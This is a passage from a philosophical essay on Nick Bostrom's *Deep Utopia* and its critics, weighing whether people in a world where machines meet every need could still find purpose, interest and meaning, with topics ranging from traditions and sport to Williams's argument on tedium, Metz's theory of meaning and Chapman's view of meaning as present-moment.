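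They also require people to go on wanting things from one another. Greenberg has a friend who still prefers to talk to him about her problems, but would now choose an AI over some of her other friends. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that it isn't obvious how people will choose. He wonders whether the preference for human company is a "generational thing" that people who grow up with artificial companions won't share. Greenberg says it matters a lot to him whether a companion is conscious, but Bostrom suspects that most people would get used to the machines and forget the question. If he's right, many people might end up with charming companions that need nothing from them. A conscious companion with its own wishes could give its owner a purpose, as Ben does for Anna, but not if its designers had made it perfectly easy to please.

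### Traditions, ancestors and quiet values

Bostrom thinks that subtler versions of the two-person case are common, and that most natural purposes in a solved world would come from them. Many people want their traditions to continue, and some traditions continue only if people practise them. If a congregation built robots to perform its rituals, the tradition would have stopped. Alexander observes that nobody can build a robot to fast for them on Yom Kippur. He adds that an atheist might get a similar purpose from honouring ancestors. For example, a hard-working grandmother may have wanted her descendants to remember her, which only they can do.

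The grandmother's wish is less exposed to autopotency than Ben's because she is dead and can't change it. Her grandchildren could make themselves stop caring about it, but that wouldn't fulfil her request. A tradition is somewhere in between, since one member can't abolish it by changing her mind, but it would end if every member did.

Not everyone agrees that the dead can have a claim on us. Ben would be disappointed if Anna let him down, but the grandmother would never find out. Remembering her may also deserve only an evening a year and some care over the photographs, which leaves most of a very long life to fill.

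Bostrom would reply that people have many more reasons like this than they notice. He calls them quiet values and compares them to the stars, which are still there during the day but can't be seen because the sun is too bright. The sun stands for urgent needs, such as fighting injustice and preventing pain. If people dealt with all of those, they would begin to see reasons that now seem too faint to matter. Many of these would be aesthetic. The significance of a work of art often depends on who made it, why and by what means, and Bostrom thinks lives could become more like artworks in this respect. A person might care about the shape of her life as a whole, or about doing something gracefully by her own effort. A machine can't do that for her, because part of what matters is that she did it.

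He also says that people in a solved world should give quiet values more weight than we do, just as pupils widen at night to let in more light. A less flattering explanation of why they might do so is that people with no other purposes could talk themselves into caring about ritual, as Suits's utopians did with hand-built houses. The best evidence against this is that poor families, who have plenty of urgent needs, often spend money they can hardly spare on a proper funeral. Some of that spending is about status, but it would be hard to explain all of it that way, which suggests that people who are far from idle already care about some quiet values.

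But noticing subtler values doesn't make them more important. It seems right for someone with no emergencies to spend a whole afternoon tending her grandmother's grave. If she came to feel about the flowers the way a surgeon feels about a patient, she would be giving them too much importance.

Alexander asks whether utopians could make a unique contribution that directly affects many living people. He thinks maybe not, but adds that most people don't do so now and are "just sort of getting by". That is true, but most of those people have a child or a colleague who would struggle without them, and deep redundancy takes away that ordinary usefulness too.

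### Sport and worship

Alexander also doubts that sport and religion would survive in a form worth having. He starts with weightlifting, which is exciting partly because we don't fully understand how a lifter's biology and training determine success. If scientists did understand this, a computer could use your genes and training plan to predict exactly how much you would lift in two years. Only the few people with the best genes would bother to compete, and the winner would be whoever followed the perfect programme most exactly. If one lifter missed a session for his mother's funeral, his rival would win the gold medal. Baseball would be harder to predict, but only because of things like gusts of air.

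Alexander's second worry is that athletes could buy their bodies. If everyone has a robot body, the richest player gets the best one and wins. Genetic engineering or careful choice of parents would have a similar effect. A sport could ban unfair advantages, but he thinks it would be hard even to define them, and that most sporting "talent" would consist of arguing over the definitions.

The worry about prediction applies much more to watching sport than to doing it. A woman who wants to lift a hundred kilos may still want to after a computer predicts that she will manage it in March, because the forecast assumes that she does the training. She would lose the hope of doing better than anyone expected, which is a real loss, but she would still have artificial purpose in Bostrom's sense.

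If players could buy better bodies, a league could give every player the same body, just as some motor-racing series give every driver the same car so that the driving decides the race. But in a plastic utopia players could also buy skill and determination, and if the league made those equal too, only luck would separate them. The league would have to leave some differences between players alone, and its choice of which ones would be fairly arbitrary. Sports already make arbitrary choices when they set weight classes or specify equipment, and people still care who wins. Winning would also stay scarce, because it is a positional good.

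Alexander asks what would happen to religion if vastly more intelligent people worked out which one, if any, is true. If the answer is atheism, there would be no god to worship. If one religion is true and its followers know exactly what each act of worship achieves, he thinks going to church would be like doing their taxes. He also asks how people could pray with no unmet needs, or atone if they could edit out their sinfulness.

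The comparison with taxes fits worship that aims to avoid punishment. But many believers already feel certain and don't worship for that reason, and people with no unmet needs could still give thanks. Proof of atheism wouldn't end every religious tradition either, since many people who don't believe in God celebrate Christmas or Passover with their families. Atonement would be harder to preserve, because someone who can remove a fault by pressing a button has no need to struggle with it, and many religions regard that struggle as a large part of a good life.

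### Places without the technology

Alexander says the only sentences in *Deep Utopia* that he appreciated without reservation were a few passing references to zones where utopia is suspended. Some climbers might feel that climbing Everest doesn't count unless they could die doing it. In such a zone, no machines would catch them if they fell, and death would be permanent. Unlike the golfer, who can ignore her rules at any time, a climber hanging from a ledge can't opt out of the danger.

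Bostrom doesn't develop the idea, and Alexander sees a problem with it. He imagines a climber who falls into a crevasse and, as she lies dying, shouts that she regrets her choice and wants someone to save her. If the machines always come when a climber calls, she was never in much danger. If they never come, a society that could easily save her lets her die while she begs for help. Alexander suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, but then asks whether it should be legal to enter a zone without one.

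One argument for leaving her there is that she made the decision calmly and knew what it meant. Another is that rescuing everyone who changed their mind would remove the danger that other climbers came for. But she is now asking to live, and she will die if she is left there. We usually let people withdraw their consent to something dangerous, even when this greatly inconveniences others, and it's hard to see why a wish for more exciting mountaineering should be an exception.

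One compromise would be to let only human volunteers attempt the rescue, on foot and with ropes. The climber could call for help without being sure of getting it, as on a mountain today. A stranger's life would also depend on the rescuers, which would be very rare in utopia. But machines outside the zone could still save her, and if the volunteers came too late, she would have died because the machines were kept out to preserve the danger.

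Alexander imagines people going further, to farms where they would go hungry if the corn failed, or into a simulation where they live as Napoleon with little or no memory of utopia. Forgetting utopia would make the struggle feel urgent in a way that golf doesn't, but it would also bring them close to Nozick's experience machine. A person living as Napoleon wouldn't be leading anyone unless the simulated soldiers were conscious, and conscious soldiers would suffer and die for that person's recreation.

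Somebody would have to decide which of these places to allow. Alexander remarks that Bostrom barely touches on politics, which could itself be a source of purpose because disputes like this one would remain however rich people became. A machine might well give better advice on whether to rescue the climber. But citizens who want to govern themselves can't have a machine do it for them, just as Ben can't get Anna's speech from a machine.

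## Interest and meaning when nothing needs doing

Someone with plenty of purposes could still find that her life had become dull. People in a plastic utopia need not age, so they would have far more time than anyone before them to run out of things that deserve their interest.

### Whether a long life must become tedious

Bernard Williams's essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) gives the best-known argument that people who lived long enough would run out of things that interest them. He took the title from a Karel Čapek play about a woman who drinks an elixir of life and stays 42 for three hundred years. By then, everything that could happen to a person of her character has happened to her. Cold and indifferent, she refuses another dose and dies.

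Williams starts from categorical desires, his term for desires that give a person a reason to stay alive. Someone who wants lunch wants it only on the assumption that she'll be alive and hungry, but wanting to finish a novel or see her daughter grow up gives her a reason to go on living. Death is bad for her as long as she has such desires. Williams thinks that in an endless life she would eventually run out of them. If her character stays the same, she will one day have done everything a person like her could care about. If it changes enough for new things to interest her, it's unclear why she should look forward to that future now, since whoever enjoys it won't share her aims.

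According to Hauskeller's *When Death Comes Too Late* (2021), most critics have rejected this argument. The second half of the argument seems weaker to me than the first. People's characters already change a great deal between ten and sixty, and few children would want to die at twenty to avoid becoming someone with different interests. If the change were slow enough, a person might change a great deal without ever losing touch with who she was. In a July 2024 Goodreads review of *Deep Utopia*, James notes that this may limit how fast people should enhance themselves.

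Autopotency offers a faster cure for boredom, because a person could switch it off, but her life would be as dull as before. Bostrom therefore separates the feeling of being interested from interestingness, the quality of deserving interest. Williams had already remarked that someone who isn't bored may just not be noticing or reflecting enough.

Boredom is also useful, as pain is. Bayesian Investor quotes Bostrom's idea of an "exoskin", an invisible layer of sensors that would pull a hand off a hot plate without causing pain. Bostrom suggests a similar prosthesis for boredom, which James compares to a warning light. It would alert a person that her days had become repetitive without making her feel bored. But someone has to decide when it should alert her, and that requires an account of what makes a life interesting.

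### The xylophone, the tea and the kaleidoscope

Interest might depend on novelty, but then it would start to decline long before anyone turned three hundred. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Bostrom concedes that his lectures will probably never be as interesting to his students as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. A first xylophone adds a lot to everything a baby has experienced so far, and no later experience can add as large a percentage.

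The rate of novelty in our lives falls after infancy, yet few people conclude that life gets worse from the first birthday on. Bostrom suggests that adults gain in sophistication what they lose in rate of progress. He adds that people who miss childhood may be missing something else, such as having parents to look after them and whole days to play. So a falling rate of novelty doesn't by itself make a life worse, or if it does, most of the harm has happened by the time we start school.

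Other goods don't depend on novelty. Bostrom allows that a few decades of study might exhaust what one person can get from Shakespeare, but thinks the same person could still enjoy her 162,330th cup of tea as much as ever. The number seems to be a joke about Peer, Greg Egan's immortal with a passion for table legs. Eliezer Yudkowsky complains in *Complex Novelty* that he could imagine carving one table leg, if he could learn something non-obvious from it, "but not 162,329", which is one less than Bostrom's number.

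Yudkowsky's complaint doesn't apply to drinking tea, because nobody drinks it to learn something. The tea drinker only enjoys her tea, whereas Peer is fascinated by table legs that don't deserve fascination. Tea is a weaker answer to Williams, since it is pleasant if you are going to be alive anyway but hardly a reason to live another century. The pleasure of evenings with an old friend renews itself in much the same way, though, and plenty of people would stay alive for those evenings.

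Bostrom's third example concerns people who have stopped growing altogether. He imagines their lives as a "living kaleidoscope", which keeps producing new patterns from fixed rules within fixed limits. Chess also has fixed rules, and Claude Shannon estimated that about 10^120 games are possible. A player who finished one every hour for a billion years would play fewer than 10^13. She would never have to repeat a game, but she might have seen every *kind* of game long before the end.

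How much variety her life contains therefore depends on which differences count. James points out that scale matters too, because a universe filled with copies of one varied planet would be very uninteresting. But the copying would not make any inhabitant's day duller, so one life seems the right scale for asking what people would live for.

Alexander reports Bostrom's suggestion that people who run out of art could adjust their standards a little and draw finer distinctions. Up to a point this is ordinary education, as when someone learns to hear a difference that was already there between two recordings of a sonata. But if she keeps drawing finer distinctions indefinitely, she will end up comparing grains of sand and won't be much better off than Peer.

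Discovery may be in shorter supply than variety. On the loosest standard, any new fact counts as a discovery, so people could go on forever by counting very high or staring at quantum noise. On the strictest standard James describes, a discovery counts only if nobody has made it before and the discoverer was pursuing a goal beyond the search itself. A civilisation would use up these discoveries and could do nothing to slow the process. But most people alive today have never made one and still have lives worth living, so meeting the strictest standard can't be a condition of a good life.

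A more sensible standard is whether something is new to the person. Bostrom told Bi that people with very long lives might want to spread the answers to life's mysteries over thousands of years. Ignorance could become scarce, and they might save some for a special occasion, like a rare bottle of champagne. They might do this even if a machine could tell them everything at once, just as readers of detective novels avoid spoilers and don't mind that the author knows who did it.

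I think the supply of interesting things would last far beyond any present lifespan, though fewer and fewer of them would be first discoveries. How much that matters depends on what kind of interest one cares about. After reading Bostrom's many pages on the subject, Bayesian Investor was sure only of being confused about which kind they cared about.

### Metz's theory, and loving the good

Utopians could also give themselves a sense of meaning. Alexander observes that people already often call a drug trip or a mystical vision the most meaningful experience of their lives. On a subjective account, a life is meaningful if it seems so to the person living it, so everyone in utopia could easily have a meaningful life. The worry that utopian lives would lack meaning remains only on objective accounts.

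Bostrom tests his utopia against the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's objective theory of meaning. In *Précis of Meaning in Life*, Metz (2015) says roughly that a life is especially meaningful insofar as a person directs robust and sophisticated reasoning towards the fundamental conditions of human existence. A condition is fundamental if it accounts for much else about human life. Space-time and gravity are fundamental to our environment, community to a society, and character to how a person lives.

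The theory is meant to explain why morality, knowledge and art seem to give life more meaning than other pursuits. On this view, Einstein's work was meaningful because he used his reason to understand space and time, on which much else depends. Someone who counted the blades of grass on a lawn with equal ingenuity would gain little meaning from it, since very little depends on how many there are. An earlier formula, which Metz repeats in a reply to a critic, also requires people to orient their reason towards such conditions "in a substantial way", so a passing thought about gravity isn't enough.

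Hammerton reports that, as Bostrom reads the theory, life in deep utopia would lack a crucial ingredient, because people whose efforts are redundant can't be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough that they could still love and appreciate the good around them, with better opportunities to do so than we have.

Metz's own summary is more favorable to the utopians than this reading. He writes that engaging with fundamental conditions can mean discovering or learning what they are, protecting them, or expressing respect or appreciation for them. Someone who works until she understands gravity and is awed by it seems to qualify, even if she adds nothing to physics.

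She might not qualify if she had the understanding installed overnight, because she would hardly have used her reason. In his critical review, *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*, Stephen Kershnar includes among the things the theory has to explain that meaning comes particularly from bringing about virtue or excellence in oneself. Machines would not stop a utopian from doing this the slow way, and if the reasoning counts, a shortcut to the result would not make the slow way pointless.

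But it would be odd if a good student of relativity had as meaningful a life as Einstein. Meaning comes in degrees on Metz's theory, which suggests that utopians could have a fair amount of it but would miss out on the most impressive kind, as almost everyone does now.

Appreciating the good without doing anything for it looks like an excuse today, but it wouldn't be one in a solved world. Suppose a father loves his grown-up son, who lives abroad and is healthy, happy and in need of nothing. Nobody thinks less of the father's love because he has no occasion to help. If the son were ill and the father only thought of him fondly, we would doubt that he loved him at all. Today the world is more like the sick son. Still, even the father of the healthy son might reasonably wish that his son sometimes needed him, so Bostrom's question about what purpose remains has a good answer only if we don't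 expect love to replace everything that being useful provided.

### Bostrom's own account

Bostrom then develops a theory he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Some reviewers attribute it to Metz, but Hammerton credits Bostrom and describes it as a somewhat original combination of familiar elements. According to the definition quoted by a Goodreads reader, a purpose is the meaning of a person's life if and only if it is encompassing for her, she has strong reason to embrace it, and that reason comes from a context of justification "external to [her] mundane existence".

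An encompassing purpose takes up a large part of someone's life and shapes the rest. Raising a family can do this, unlike returning a library book.

The second condition makes the theory objective by requiring that the person have a strong reason to embrace the purpose. Embracing it isn't enough, even if doing so feels wonderful. Peer therefore can't make table legs the meaning of his life by rewiring himself to adore them.

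The third, "transcendental" condition is that the reason must come from beyond the ordinary business of her life, such as her career or her comfort. God's plan would be one source if God exists, and a great moral cause might be another. None of the three conditions requires her to produce value, so Hammerton thinks a redundant person can satisfy them by loving and appreciating the good.

Ruth, a hypothetical resident of a plastic utopia, is three hundred years old. She has decided to learn about the lives of people who died before anyone could cure ageing, one person a day, and to remember them. Machines have already compiled the records and could recite them perfectly, but Ruth thinks a database doesn't care about the dead and that they deserve somebody who does.

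Her purpose is certainly encompassing. More than 100 billion people have been born, so studying one a day would take her over 270 million years, although most of them left no trace for her to study. Her purpose also seems to meet the third condition, because her reason comes from what those people did and suffered, not from wanting a hobby. A golfer who played every day for three centuries only for fun would not meet this condition.

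The second condition is harder to meet. Ruth has *some* reason to remember the dead, but it's much less clear that she has a strong reason to devote her life to it. The thousandth stranger has as good a claim on her as the first, but other people could remember him instead, and he won't know either way. Most of Bostrom's quiet values give similarly weak reasons, which don't become strong just because there are no emergencies.

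Ruth could reply that her purpose is broader than keeping records. She wants to love what is good wherever she finds it, and she looks for it among the dead. That reason may be strong enough, because good things seem to deserve love whether or not they need anything from her. A religious believer would find a strong enough reason more easily, if the religion is true. For everyone else, the theory shows what a meaningful life in utopia would have to be like but leaves open how many people could have one.

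### Is the need for purpose local?

In April 2024 Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, questioned whether people need a purpose. He thinks Bostrom asks about people much like Bostrom himself, leftist academics in rich Western societies. Bostrom briefly mentions that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. McCluskey finds this a stronger argument than Bostrom's main ones and can't see why Bostrom treats it as a minor detail. McCluskey expects his own feelings about purpose would change a lot if he lived for millions of years.

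Metz's method gives this objection some support. He tests theories of meaning largely by how well they fit intuitions prominent in Anglo-American philosophy, and he says he doesn't discuss East Asian traditions thoroughly. When a journal devoted an issue to his book, four of the contributors who wanted an entirely different approach worked in those traditions. Metz replied that their approach could usefully supplement his but should not replace it.

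But the Eastern evidence is less one-sided than McCluskey suggests. Many Buddhists warn against clinging to goals, but in the Mahayana tradition people also vow to help free all sentient beings from suffering, which is about as broad as a purpose can be. An objective theorist can also say that a culture might be wrong about meaning, as it might be about medicine, though the mistaken culture could be ours. McCluskey's point should at least make us less confident that a life without purpose is a bad one, which strengthens the case for utopia.

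### Weighing the loss

In his November 2024 review, Hammerton accepts that purpose matters but wants an account of how to weigh pleasure against lost meaning, and a systematic defence of Bostrom's theory against its rivals. He grants that it is at least one plausible theory on which utopians can have very meaningful lives. He suggests that Bostrom might answer that he never meant to go deeply into technical value theory.

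Bostrom may not need exact weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that life today contains one unit each of enjoyment and meaning, that life in utopia contains ten units of enjoyment and half a unit of meaning, and that the two goods add up. Utopia would then be worse only for someone who gave a unit of meaning more than eighteen times the weight of a unit of enjoyment. James reads the book roughly this way, as showing that you'd have to care a great deal about some very particular and strict kinds of value not to be better off in utopia.

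The calculation assumes that one good can be traded for the other. Metz treats happiness and meaning as distinct goods that each help make a life worth choosing, which leaves room for such a trade. But someone who thinks that no amount of pleasure could make up for a pointless life will reject the calculation, and Bostrom has no argument that would change their mind.

Bostrom's view is harder to defend against rival theories of meaning. Ruth's life may have a lot of meaning if his theory is right, but it has very little if meaning requires producing value. To defend his theory, he could point to lives that seem meaningful although they achieved nothing, such as that of a doctor who spends forty years on a vaccine that never works. That example shows that a meaningful life doesn't require success, but it may still require a chance of success, which the doctor had and the utopians would not.

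### Work, and the here and now

The philosopher Miloš Agatonović (2025) argues in *Humanology* that Bostrom's thought experiment leaves out an intrinsic tie between work and the meaning and values in human life. He considers it unrealistic to assume that a technologically mature society would need human labour. But he notes that people have traditionally realised themselves through work, and he worries that in a world of autonomous machines humanity could become enslaved by its own ideas.

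How serious the loss of work is depends on what counts as work. If it means a job, some people already live well without one. Agatonović cites Jon Elster's discussion of the Marxist ideal, in which people realise themselves by developing their abilities and using them in the outside world. A utopian who spends a decade learning to build a house, and then builds it, has realised herself in this sense. If self-realisation also requires meeting a need that nobody else could meet as well, she hasn't achieved it, but then the problem is deep redundancy rather than the loss of work itself.

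David Chapman's essay *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (October 2026) considers what would be meaningful if superintelligence had brought about a eucatastrophe, a sudden turn of events that averts disaster. Chapman disputes how much people would lose along with their jobs, saying that work is meaningful only for a minority. Many others enjoy the companionship but find the work itself tedious, and he suggests that they could keep the companionship in a much improved version of village life.

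Chapman also thinks that people who look for transcendent, cosmic or eternal meaning won't find it, and will come to look down on the meanings they have. He sees even hope as a way of avoiding the present, so we may be better off if superintelligence leaves us nothing to hope for. Meaning "is only ever right here and right now", and he doubts that much of it would disappear. Particular meanings fade all the time, as when someone stops caring about an old affair, and new ones replace them.

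This conflicts with Bostrom's third condition, that the reason for a purpose must come from beyond ordinary life. Chapman has a point, because a friendship can matter enormously without that kind of reason, and it would be strange to call a life full of such friendships meaningless. Bostrom could agree that the friendships are valuable and keep the word "meaning" for something rarer, but then it would be less obvious why everyone should want meaning.

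Chapman's reassurance is weaker for the things machines would change. A woman who finds meaning in feeding her baby does so partly because the baby is hungry and needs her, and that need is as much a part of the here and now as the baby's smile. New meanings have always replaced old ones, but new needs kept arising as they did.

Chapman also assumes that if people survive and remain human, they "won't be all that different". That assumption fits a solved world where people leave their own minds unchanged. In a plastic utopia, people could be as different as they liked, and Peer finds his table legs meaningful right here and right now. To explain why an evening with a friend is better than that, Chapman would need to appeal to something other than Peer's present experience.
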